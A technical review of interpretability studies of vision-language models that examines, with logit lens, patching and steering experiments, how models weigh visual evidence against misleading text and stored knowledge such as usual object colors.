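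Some of the gains on PhD-icc may have another explanation. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and three of the five models started well below that, so any change that made their answers more random would have raised their accuracy. This cannot explain the gains in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which started above 50%. Those two gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that the middle layers held useful information.

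The MDR may be positive for reasons unrelated to the picture. The logit lens can favor some words at a given layer whatever the input, and the right answers in Conflict-VQA may often be words that a model would guess without seeing the picture. For example, "yellow" could lead at layer 20 because the model recognized the banana's color, or because bananas are usually yellow.

Questions about whether an object is present have a more systematic problem, because the instructions for writing them always make "no" the answer that matches the picture and "yes" the answer that matches the text. A middle layer generally biased toward "no" would produce a positive MDR on all of them. Repeating the questions with a blank picture would show how much of the early lead depends on visual evidence.

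Averages can also create the appearance of a switch. Suppose four failures have middle-layer margins of +4, +3, −1 and −2, and all end at −3. The average goes from +1 to −3, although only two of the four ever favored the picture. Li and colleagues could settle this by reporting the share of failures in which the picture's answer led over several consecutive layers.

Even an individual reading that changes sign late might not represent a single override. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the top prediction switched repeatedly between the picture's answer and the text's answer from layer to layer when the two sources were about equally persuasive. When one source was much easier, the prediction settled early on that source's answer. A method that selects one transition in each run could therefore report the last of several switches as the point where the text overrode a stable visual answer.

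Logit-lens readings also cannot show what causes an answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used a similar reading to choose layers, but patching the last token at those layers almost never switched the model to the competing answer. A preference that is readable at the last token may therefore have little control over the answer. That study used pictures that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, so its result may not carry over to false sentences.

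For late-layer textual override, the first part of the test has suggestive support in LLaVA-1.6-7B, subject to the problems with the filter and the averages. The second part is met because failures are defined as cases in which the model gave the text's answer. For the third part, the paired descriptions are good evidence that the false statement causes many of the errors, but the only evidence that it does so at a late layer comes from the logit lens.

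### Changing which source the model reads

Pan and colleagues provide causal evidence about the same kind of conflict. For each example, they ran the model with the picture alone, the text alone and both together. They then took one attention head at a time and replaced its output at the last prompt token in the combined run with its output from the picture-only or text-only run. For each replacement, they measured how much the margin between the picture's answer and the text's changed.

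A head scored highly only if its output from the picture-only run moved the margin toward the picture and its output from the text-only run moved it toward the text. To calculate the score, the researchers took the smaller of the two effects, counted negative effects as zero, and averaged the result over examples. If a head moved the margin by 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, its score for that example was 0.2. Ten examples were enough to select 30 heads out of more than 1,000.

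To steer the model, the researchers changed how much these heads attend to each source. They added a number to the attention scores of the trusted source's tokens and subtracted the same number from those of the other source, before the scores were converted to weights. For the strongest head, this number was about 30, which multiplies the relative weight of the trusted source by e^60, so in practice that head gets no information from the other source.

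The table shows the effect of steering Qwen3-VL-8B toward the picture on a benchmark of contradictory pictures and texts.

| Heads steered | Picture's answer | Text's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| 30 random heads | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| 30 selected heads | 79.5% | 5.3% |
| All heads | 77.1% | 6.1% |

Steering the selected heads in the opposite direction made the model give the text's answer 86.8% of the time. The random controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Choosing the right layers accounted for less than a quarter of the improvement, so which heads were steered mattered much more than their depth.

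This experiment shows that a small set of heads can control whether the model answers from the picture or the text. It does not confirm a late override, because the steering applies at every token position and may prevent the text's answer from forming. In that case, the model would never have had a correct visual answer to restore. Alternatively, the same heads may normally introduce the false claim after the picture's answer has become the most likely one.

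The descriptions in Conflict-VQA could help separate these possibilities if researchers added a third kind. For the man with gray hair, they would write a description that leaves out his hair color and keep the question only if the model then answers "gray". They would then patch activations from that run into the run whose description says "blond". The picture comes first and is the same in both runs, so the image tokens would match exactly and the patches would involve only text positions.

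The researcher would patch the answer position layer by layer, and patch the words of the description separately. Suppose "gray" leads in the target run from layer 12 to layer 20 of 32. If patching the answer position has no effect until layer 21 but restores "gray" by layer 25, the false word reached the answer position after the visual answer had taken the lead, as a late override requires. If the patch already restores "gray" at layer 10, the false word was influencing the answer position before the apparent switch, and the lens reading gave the wrong time.

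## A wrongly colored object against stored knowledge

Late-layer textual override might suggest that late layers generally favor language over pictures. Li and colleagues, who described the pattern, think the large share of text in training may give the deeper layers a strong bias toward language. Deng and colleagues also blame that share for text bias. If Li and colleagues are right, those layers should also favor an object's usual color over the color in the picture.

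A picture of a blue strawberry can test whether a model answers from the image or from stored knowledge, because the answer "red" could come only from stored knowledge. In most of the experiments, the picture's color prevails over the stored color, often in the second half of the language model.

### Recolored objects

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, the dataset that most of this research uses. Some of its objects come from a study in which people listed typical features of things. The researchers kept an object if at least 30% of participants named the same color for it, and they used GPT-4o to supply usual colors for more objects. They then found a picture of each object on a white background and changed its hue, keeping the texture and shading. For the new color, they chose one that LLaVA-NeXT gave a low probability for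 that object. The original version has 575 recolored objects, and later studies use 469 or 493 of them. A second part reverses relative sizes, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry.

Three VLMs answered two kinds of question about the recolored objects. When the question was about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?", they were right 82% to 84% of the time. When it was about the object in general, such as "What color are most strawberries?", they were right only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when the picture showed the usual color. The models often answered the general questions with the color in the picture, even though the picture was irrelevant.

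The logit lens showed that, after a "most" question, the usual color became more likely in the middle and late layers, and the shown color then overtook it near the output. This late change favored the picture, whereas in Li and colleagues' banana example a false description displaced the visible color. The average curve doesn't describe every case. The favored color changed at some layer in 58% of cases in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

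Golovanevsky and colleagues also computed the average difference between the last token's activations after "this" and "most" questions, and added it at several layers to steer the model. Steering toward the shown color corrected 90% to 94% of the answers that were originally wrong, while steering toward the usual color corrected 46% to 57%. They built and tested these vectors on the same dataset, so the rates might be lower for new objects. The gap between the rates still suggests that it is easier to steer the model toward the shown color than toward the remembered one.

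### Patching between two questions

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* looked for the components behind this difference in five VLMs, using 469 recolored objects. It used two forms of question, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" Without a conflict, the models were 86% to 96% accurate. When they were asked about the usual color and the picture showed the wrong one, accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%.

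The researchers excluded two objects whose old and new colors overlapped. When they analyzed each model's internals, they used only the pictures for which that model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of the remaining 467, depending on the model. The results therefore describe how models report the usual color despite the picture, and are less informative about the failures, which outnumbered successes in four of the five models.

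The researchers ran the model on each picture once with each question. They then copied the last token's state from one run into the other, layer by layer and in both directions. If a state from the "usually" run changes the answer from "blue" to "red", it carries something that favors stored knowledge. Copying in the other direction shows which states favor the picture.

To locate the decision, they found the shortest series of consecutive layers accounting for at least 80% of the total rise in the patching score. This window was 7 to 16 layers long and began 52% to 76% of the way through the language model. Patches from the "here" run also took effect earlier. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they changed half the answers by layer 18, while patches in the other direction did so by layer 21. In LLaVA-NeXT, which has 32 layers, the corresponding layers were 12 and 31. The researchers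 conclude that the picture's answer is available by default and that stored knowledge has to override it.

As with the news outlets, the layer at which answers flip also depends on the margins before patching. If "red" leads by 1.0 after "usually" and "blue" leads by 5.0 after "here", a patch from the "here" run changes the answer once its score passes 1.0 / 6.0, or 0.17. For a patch in the other direction, the score must pass 5.0 / 6.0, or 0.83. Unequal margins probably don't explain the whole difference, because the patching scores, which adjust for the distance between the runs, also rose at earlier layers for patches from the "here" run.

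A harder problem is that both runs use the same picture and differ only in the question. The patch may carry only the information that the question was about this particular strawberry, and later layers would then look up its color. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* acknowledges this and proposes combining both questions with both versions of the picture.

Suppose that, for a blue strawberry, an attention head adds 1.5 to the margin of "red" over "blue" when the question contains "usually" and subtracts 0.5 when it contains "here". Changing the question thus shifts the head's contribution by 2.0. If the shift is also 2.0 for a red strawberry, the head is responding to the wording. If it is only 0.2, the head acts mainly when the picture and stored knowledge conflict.

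### Routing heads and writing heads

The researchers next patched individual attention heads and selected those whose effects, measured by a combined score, were more than two standard deviations from the average. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads met this threshold, including "suppressing" heads, which worked against the patched answer. The "promoting" heads, which helped to produce it, made up 1.6% to 3.8%.

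These percentages are weak evidence that few heads matter, because the threshold would select about 4.6% of heads if the scores were normally distributed. The effect of disabling those heads is stronger evidence.

The selected heads appear to have two roles. *Routing heads* influence which information reaches the answer position. In the Qwen2.5-VL models and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave the image an average of 19 to 24 percentage points more of their total attention after the "here" question than after the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally after both questions, so they apparently changed the content they passed on instead.

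*Writing heads* act later and add the answer itself to the residual stream. To find them, the researchers took the difference between a head's outputs after the two questions and applied the model's output map to it. For a few late heads, the shown color was among the 20 highest-ranked words in over 80% of cases. For most of the other selected heads, the color almost never ranked that high, even though patching them had strong effects. In the strawberry example, a routing head might direct attention from the blue surface to the word "strawberry", and a writing head would then raise the logit of "red".

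### What happens without these heads

Silencing all the promoting heads at the last token changed most of the answers based on stored knowledge but few of those based on the picture.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually", recolored object | Pictures analyzed | Knowledge-based answers changed | Picture-based answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
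| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Silencing the suppressing heads changed only 0.5% to 19.2% of the knowledge-based answers, so silencing just any influential heads doesn't produce the large effect. The effect is more concentrated in some models than in others. Silencing a single head in PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of these answers, while silencing the strongest head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 9.4%.

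The difference between the two kinds of answer may again partly reflect their margins, since a narrow lead is easier to overturn. Reporting the average change in margin for both would show how much of the difference remains.

The results also depend on how the researchers selected the heads. They repeated the analysis with the same question but a different picture, for example changing a red strawberry to a blue one. This comparison should find heads that carry the visible color. Silencing those heads changed 40.6% of picture-based answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.4% and 3.8% of knowledge-based answers.

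In those two models, picture-based answers therefore also depend on particular heads, and comparing the two questions had largely missed those heads. Across all five models, the second analysis changed 1.8% to 40.6% of picture-based answers, well below the 68% to 96% of knowledge-based answers changed in the main experiment. Picture-based answers look more robust than knowledge-based ones, but calling them the "default" may be too strong.

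### Unusual scenes

Color might be a special case, because a model can name it without understanding much about the scene. Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied a wider range of conflicts in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (ACL 2026). They built WHOOPS-AHA!, a dataset of strange pictures paired with ordinary unfinished sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the sentence, LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. Given the picture as well, it assigned 26% to "sun" and 17% to "moon".

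Ortu and colleagues kept 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3 12B in which the model favored the usual word without the picture. With the picture added, LLaVA-NeXT still favored the usual word in 27% of its examples. For Gemma 3, the paper gives 24% in one place and 18% in another. The unfinished sentence doesn't specify whether to use the picture or stored knowledge, unlike a question with "here" or "usually", so neither ending is clearly an error.

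The logit lens showed that attention layers in the upper part of the model tended to favor the word matching the picture, most strongly in the last four layers of LLaVA-NeXT, while perceptrons there tended to favor the usual word, most strongly in the last layer. A late layer can therefore contain support for both answers, so it is misleading to describe the whole layer as favoring one.

The researchers then selected the 20 attention heads that most favored the picture's word and the 20 that most favored the usual one. Both groups were concentrated in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favoring the picture's word directed about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with just under 30% for the other group. To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers changed their attention at the last token:

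attention to the image, in heads favoring the picture = (1 − λ) × original attention

attention to the text, in heads favoring the usual word = (1 + λ) × original attention

λ sets the strength and direction of the change. In LLaVA-NeXT, varying λ between −3 and 3 could raise the share of cases in which the usual word won from 27% to 74% or lower it to 16%. In Gemma 3, the share rose to 83%. Applying the change to 100 random heads had little effect.

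The largest effects come from λ = 3, a setting that could not occur in a normal run. The first formula then multiplies attention to the image by −2, which subtracts the image's contribution instead of just removing it. The measure also compares only two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the usual word's average rank in the whole vocabulary worsened from 3 to 31 at this setting, so "moon" could score higher than "sun" without being the word the model would produce.

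Ortu and colleagues also checked whether the heads that favor the picture are needed for seeing in general. They removed those heads' attention to the image and tested whether the models could tell if objects were present in ordinary photographs. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma 3, so this task didn't depend on those heads. But the check used λ = 1, so it doesn't rule out wider damage at the stronger settings.

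### Finding the part of the picture responsible

The same heads can help locate the evidence behind an unexpected answer. On 20 pictures, the researchers outlined the object that made the scene strange, such as oranges on an operating table, and computed

attention ratio = average attention on the object / average attention on the background

The median ratio was 4.41 in Gemma 3 and 2.05 in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with close to 1 for random heads. A common alternative, which uses gradients to estimate how much each image token affects the answer, reached 1.74 and 1.88. The heads were much better than the gradient method at locating the object in Gemma 3, but only slightly better in LLaVA-NeXT.

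Setting the most-attended image tokens to zero made LLaVA-NeXT favor the usual word over the picture's word more often, eventually in about 80% of cases, while removing random tokens made little difference. This confirms that the selected regions contain the evidence for the picture's word. Ortu and colleagues infer that late heads pass this evidence directly to the last token. The attention patterns fit that account, but removing image tokens at the start also removes any information they would have passed to the sentence's words. Blocking only the late connection between the image tokens and the last token would test the inference better.

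The heads are not specific to one dataset. When the researchers repeated the selection on the recolored objects, 13 of the 20 picture-favoring heads were the same in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 were the same in Gemma 3. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also repeated its experiment on scenes from the same source, including a snowplow clearing sand. Silencing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of picture-based ones. Only 17 to 33 scenes per model were usable, and the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

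### The blue banana

In April 2026, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reported an apparently opposite result. When shown a blue banana, a VLM encodes the blue but still answers "yellow". The study tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 recolored objects, using the question "What color is the [object]?"

At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the shown color with the usual one. For each color, they used the highest logit among several spellings, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". The crossover layer is the first where the shown color overtakes the usual one and stays ahead at the next layer. Its average position ranged from 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus to 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B.

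A crossover in this study is a change toward the picture's color, which had the higher logit at the last layer in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. The "yellow" answers are the exceptions. Counting one of them as a late override would require evidence that "blue" led at an earlier layer of that run and then lost its lead, and the average curves don't show this.

An early crossover did not guarantee success. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% of the way through and ended with the shown color in 96% of cases, while InternVL2-8B crossed over at 66% and ended with it in only 58%. Larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL crossed over earlier and favored the picture more often. The study reports that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success rate, but this is nearly true by definition because success means that the shown color's logit is higher.

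The figures for InternVL2 need particular caution. On 293 of the same pictures, the study reports that InternVL2's accuracy before any intervention was 83.6%, far above the 58% from the logits. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the shown color ranked only between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the last layer. Neither color may have been a likely next word, perhaps because the model was about to begin a full sentence. If so, the lens was comparing two unlikely words at a position where the model was not yet choosing a color.

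The evidence that the models encode the shown color is stronger. Linear probes detected it accurately after only 10% of the layers, and they were almost equally confident whether the model later favored the shown color or the usual one. This largely meets the first part of the test for a late override, though the probes don't show that the shown color was ahead of the usual one.

### Where the color is when the model needs it

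To test causation, the researchers copied states from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, at a layer near the crossover. As in the badge experiment, replacing every token's state just makes the remaining layers continue the yellow-banana run.

Patching the image tokens alone switched 51% to 84% of answers to the usual color, while patching the text tokens alone switched at most 2%. This suggests that around the crossover, the color was still mainly in the image tokens, and later layers took it from there. In Qwen2-VL-7B the patch was at layer 18 of 28, which is further evidence that some models take information from the image in the second half of the language model.

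Patching only the last token had almost no effect, so the researchers conclude that this standard method doesn't work for VLMs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* suggests a narrower explanation. In its experiments, which changed the strawberry's color but kept the question fixed, patching the last token did take effect, in a range of layers that began in the second half of each model. The blue-banana patches were probably applied too early, when later attention layers could still retrieve the color from the unpatched image tokens.

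The researchers also tried to make three of the models follow the picture more often. They computed the average difference in activations between runs with recolored objects and runs with ordinary ones, then added it to every token at one layer. In a second version, they used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen features associated with recolored objects and weaken those associated with ordinary ones.

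The best gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest came from the second version at layer 3 of InternVL2, which corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Early layers worked best, and the simpler version had no effect at layer 19. The researchers appear to have chosen the best layer using the same pictures they report results for, which may have inflated these small gains.

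The effect was probably limited because an average over many objects contains little information about any particular object's color. It can signal that a color is unusual, but the model still has to determine that the banana is blue. The average difference between "this" and "most" questions worked much better, perhaps because it changes which source the model uses, and that change is the same for every object.

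### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. A model asked what color a banana usually is may wrongly report the color shown, while one asked the color of "the banana" may wrongly report the usual color. The same model can make both errors. In an example from *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model told to consider only the image said that a horse with an abnormal number of legs had four. Told to ignore the image, it said that a watermelon's rind was red because the picture showed a red one.

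That study also found that models relied too much on the picture for some attributes and too little for others. This helps explain why VLMs usually notice a blue strawberry but almost never count the extra stripe in an altered logo. The results for size may reflect the wording of the question more than the picture, because when the blue-banana researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the models' choices agreed with their original ones only about half the time.

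In six models from three families, *Seeing or Knowing?* traced the choice between the picture and stored knowledge to a few neighboring layers, whose depth differed between architectures. The researchers found these layers in versions they had trained to follow instructions about which source to use, because the original models too rarely did so. This training may have concentrated the decision in fewer layers than normal.

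The studies also selected their samples differently, so a component that is essential in one sample may have little influence in another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* analyzed only pictures for which a model could give both answers on request. The blue-banana study included every recolored object, and WHOOPS-AHA! included only cases where the model favored the usual word without the picture.

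Stored knowledge may also enter earlier than assumed in these experiments, in the vision encoder itself. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained probes to predict objects' usual colors from grayscale pictures. On kinds of objects absent from the probes' training set, the probes were 40% to 44% accurate in five vision encoders, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common color. Three of the encoders were trained without captions.

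When Chen and colleagues turned recolored objects gray, the probes could still predict the usual color but not the altered one. A banana's image tokens may therefore carry some information about yellow, as well as about shape, into the language model. If so, the conflict between the shown color and the usual one isn't simply between vision and language.

Across these experiments, late layers contain some components that push the answer toward the image and others that push it toward stored knowledge. With recolored objects, the answer usually matches the image.

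### From colors to logos

Like the strawberry's blue surface, a logo is visible evidence, but its meaning comes from stored knowledge. A model can name a color without knowing anything about the object, but it can link four rings or the body of a BMW to a brand name only if it has learned the association.

When a BMW has an Audi badge, each answer therefore depends on both the picture and stored knowledge. The finding that models tend to follow the picture over stored knowledge doesn't predict which brand a model will name, and heads that favor shown colors over usual ones wouldn't obviously favor either brand. An altered logo is more like the blue strawberry, because a visible detail conflicts with a remembered one.

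The extra step of recognition may also make information from a logo harder to correct. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave VLMs a text with a false fact about a person, building or artwork and then asked about that fact. The question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country instead of the one in the text for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stored artist for 4% of named artworks and 52% of pictured ones. The gap was small in Gemma-3-27B and absent for some kinds of fact.

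Paraselli and colleagues explain this by the finding of Venhoff and colleagues that models identify pictured subjects late. When a name appears in text, attention to the contradicting statement suppresses the perceptrons that would recall the stored fact. With a picture, the suppression comes too late. To test this, the researchers blocked the name's tokens from attending to the statement, which moved answers strongly toward the stored fact. Restoring the perceptrons' normal outputs removed most of that shift. The same block had little effect for pictured subjects.

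If logos work the same way, a warning that a car's badge is fake may do less to stop a model from recalling facts about the badge's brand than the same warning about a brand named in text. The study didn't include logos, so this is only a prediction. Showing the car without the badge for comparison might not solve the problem either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), placing the original picture beside an altered one helped only some of the time and made it harder to answer whether an object was present.

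The methods apply to logos better than the results do. A researcher could ask "Whose badge is on this car?" and "Which company designed this car?" about the same picture, then patch activations between the two runs in both directions. This would find heads that help the model choose between the badge and the body. The researcher could then keep the design question fixed and change only the badge, to find heads that carry the badge's influence when it should not affect the answer.

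The attention ratio can show whether the second group of heads focuses on the badge. A late override would also require that "BMW" be the leading answer before those heads act, and that silencing them restore it. With the heads silenced, the model should still name the badge correctly when asked about it. Otherwise, silencing them may only have stopped the model from recognizing the badge.

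## Whether information found inside a model was used

A researcher who claims that a model recognized a teapot before a printed word overrode that recognition has to decode "teapot" from the model's activations. Success shows that the information was available at the layer examined, but not that the model used it.

VLMs hold a lot of visual information that has no bearing on their answers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs whether a picture contained a given object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on the states from which each model produced its one-word answer. In computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects, the probes recovered nearly everything with close to perfect accuracy, including the sphere's material and the colors of objects that the question never mentioned. Finding "teapot" inside a model that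 answers "lamp" is therefore weak evidence that the teapot's shape affected the answer.

A wrong answer can have at least three explanations. The model may not have encoded the identity. It may have encoded the identity, but the information didn't affect the answer. Or the information may have favored the right answer but been outweighed by something else.

### Errors that occur despite the right evidence

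In *Encoded but Unused* (October 2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimated how often VLMs answer wrongly even though their image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, and gave the models a list of possible answers. The picture came before the question, so the question's wording could not affect the image tokens.

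Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the image tokens but uses the ranks of words instead of their probabilities. For each image token on the object, at each layer, it computes

score = competing words ranked below the right answer / all competing words

If "red" outranks 36 of 40 spellings of other colors, the score is 0.9. The researchers averaged the scores over the object's tokens to get one number per layer, then trained a classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict whether the object was red. A second probe tested for evidence of the object itself, and an error counted as "encoded" only if both probes were positive. The best pair of probes reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

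By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe itself makes mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture, which makes the probe miss the evidence more often, and computed

lower bound = 1 − (miss rate on original pictures / miss rate on noisy pictures)

For LLaVA, the probe's miss rate was 15.6% on the original pictures, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a miss rate of about 69.3% on the noisy ones. Both rates cover only the questions that the model originally got wrong. If the probe misses at least 69.3% of the time when the evidence is absent, then at most 15.6 / 69.3, or 22.5%, of LLaVA's errors occurred without the evidence, and at least 77.5% occurred with it. The lower bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

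The bound depends on the probe missing truly absent evidence at least as often as it misses noisy evidence. That could fail if the probe guesses "yellow" from a banana's shape. This seems possible because Chen and colleagues predicted usual colors from grayscale pictures. The noisy pictures would not reveal this shortcut, because noise hides the shape as well as the color. If the probe missed absent evidence only 40% of the time, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61%. The shortcut may be less common among the model's errors, though, because a model that recognized the banana could often have guessed "yellow" too.

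Despite the paper's title, these percentages include cases where the model used the evidence but something else outweighed it, because the researchers count any error with detectable evidence as a failure to use it successfully. Their photographs had no planted logo or false label, so the results concern ordinary mistakes and address only the first part of the test for a late override.

An intervention provides some causal evidence. At every layer, the researchers multiplied the relative weight of attention to the object's image tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others, but made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The probe therefore detects something that the models can sometimes use. As with the gains from CALRD, though, a corrected answer doesn't show what had displaced the evidence.

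VELens reads only the tokens inside the object's outline, but Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that image tokens with a strong causal effect on the answer often lie outside the object's region. VELens is also hard to apply to brands. The researchers note that if a model names the wrong maker of a car, it may lack the visual evidence, lack the knowledge or fail to combine them.

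### Redrawing the picture from the last layer

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues tested for visual evidence by training an image generator to redraw the picture from only the image tokens in the last layer of a VLM's language model. They left the VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B) unchanged. They trained the generator only on real photographs so that it would not learn to draw animals with extra legs.

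They then used Vo and colleagues' pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. All three VLMs scored near zero on questions about these pictures. Two people examined the redrawn versions and found the abnormal number of legs in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% of those from each of the other two models. In smaller tests with 50 pictures each, altered colors, sizes and weights remained in 92% to 98% of cases.

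These results show that the stored answer "four" overrode the visual evidence without erasing it. The image tokens still contained the extra leg after the last layer. If the leg had been erased, the redrawn animal should have had four legs. The answer position could still favor "four" because each position has its own residual stream.

Evidence of the extra leg may have reached the answer position and been outweighed by stored knowledge, or too little of it may have arrived to matter. The reconstructions can't distinguish these possibilities, because image tokens that have passed through the last layer can no longer affect the answer.

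Image tokens may stop mattering much earlier. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) patched three VLMs using pairs of pictures that differed in one small region and led to different safety judgments. In earlier layers, patching that region's tokens gave average scores of 0.34 to 0.57, while patching the same number of random image tokens gave at most 0.02. The region's effect then faded, and the judgment depended on the text after the picture until 54% to 70% of the way through the language model, when it began to depend on the final token. Information that remains in image tokens beyond that depth may have little influence on the answer.

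*Do You Remember?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its decoder produced only noise from a language model's states at image positions, although the same type of decoder could reconstruct faces from the image codes that entered the model. The researchers conclude that the states contained almost no recoverable visual information. But a failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in the states in a form that the decoder can't read.

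The two studies also required different levels of detail. Li and colleagues recovered leg counts and colors but lost much of the fine texture. Recognizing a face or a small badge may depend on such detail, so their result does not show that a person's or brand's identity would also survive.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that VLMs can use what they encode. They told six models either to consider only the image or to ignore it, and counted a success when a model favored the right answer under both instructions. The success rate averaged 14.7%. They then removed the instructions and set the activation along one learned direction to a value that favored either the image or stored knowledge. This raised the rate to 37.7%, while using a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The intervention added no information about the specific image, so in at least some of the original failures the model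 already had the evidence it needed.

### Losing without a rival cue

Evidence found inside a model can also fail to determine its answer when no logo, label or false sentence competes with it. In a small experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a researcher showed the model 39 pictures and asked whether each contained an object that was absent, such as a lamp. The model answered "yes" all 39 times. It also answered "yes" every time it was asked about an object that was present.

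The researcher inspected the image tokens with the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic developed for language models. Unlike the logit lens, it first multiplies a layer's activation h by J, a matrix that describes how small changes at that layer affect the model's later output states, averaged over many inputs. Only then does it apply the output map W:

logit lens scores = W h

Jacobian lens scores = W J h

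The result estimates which words the activation makes more likely, either immediately or later in the response.

The names of objects in the pictures had a median rank of 16 in a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The median was 111 for absent objects that the question named and 430 for absent objects that it didn't name. The question came before the picture, so the image tokens could have picked up a word such as "lamp" from it. The ordinary logit lens also separated present from absent objects, so this finding doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens.

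At the answer position, the model's preference for "yes" began rising around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curve was almost the same whether the object was present or absent, so the visual evidence barely affected the answer. When the researcher instead asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, the model gave the exact right answer in 75 of 78 trials. In two of the other three, it answered "Dalmatian" for a dog.

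This is a small study of one older model. Choosing between two objects is also easier in one respect, because the model can succeed by recognizing the dog without registering that the lamp is absent. Still, the contrast suggests that the yes-or-no format introduced a bias that outweighed the visual evidence. The same bias could distort a test of logos. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a BMW with an Audi badge is an Audi, the researcher should check that it doesn't also answer "yes" for a BMW without the Audi badge.

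*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) tested models on whether objects were present. Evidence for the right answer was readable inside the models in 95% to 100% of the cases where they wrongly said "no", but in under 5% of those where they wrongly said "yes". Most wrong "yes" answers therefore did not fit the pattern of encoded evidence being overridden by something else.

The same study tested whether the readable evidence controlled the answer. Using pairs of examples with different right answers, the researchers patched states at the layers where they could read the evidence. In all three architectures, this changed fewer than 5% of predictions. The only clear exception was one attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3. However, the patches covered only the first token, the last image token and the last text token. As in the blue-banana experiments, later layers may have retrieved the evidence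 from unpatched image tokens.

Information can also be enough to produce an answer even if the model usually relies on another source. Salazar and colleagues gave a VLM an image of random noise and replaced its text-token states at every layer with those from a run on a real picture. The model could then answer questions about the real picture. But when they swapped states between two real pictures, the answer followed the image tokens. A patching experiment that studies a conflict between two sources therefore needs to keep the competing source in place.

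Showing that a model can report information when asked a second question does not show whether it used that information to answer the first. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, gave VLMs grids of eight cards and asked them to choose three that satisfied a budget and other constraints. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could report every fact correctly on 362 of 400 grids but made a valid choice on only 5.8% of those 362.

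Dai and colleagues point out that reporting the facts and choosing the cards are separate computations, so the model may not have represented every fact correctly while choosing. The same caution applies to the lamp experiment. The question came before the picture, so even the image tokens could differ between the yes-or-no question and the choice between two objects.

### When a reading finds nothing

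In the opposite case, Yang and colleagues looked for the right answer inside Gemma-3-4B and did not find it. They gave the model a picture of a six-fingered hand with the words "The number of fingers in the image is", and it answered five. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as "7" and "1", and the researchers found no feature for the number six or for six objects. They did find a path from the image through a visual feature for hands and features for five to the answer "5".

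This evidence suggests that the model had not encoded six, so the usual number of fingers had no correct count to override. The model could represent some counts, since other pictures activated a feature for groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues think the vision encoder probably failed to represent the sixth finger properly, but they don't rule out that the model ignored it.

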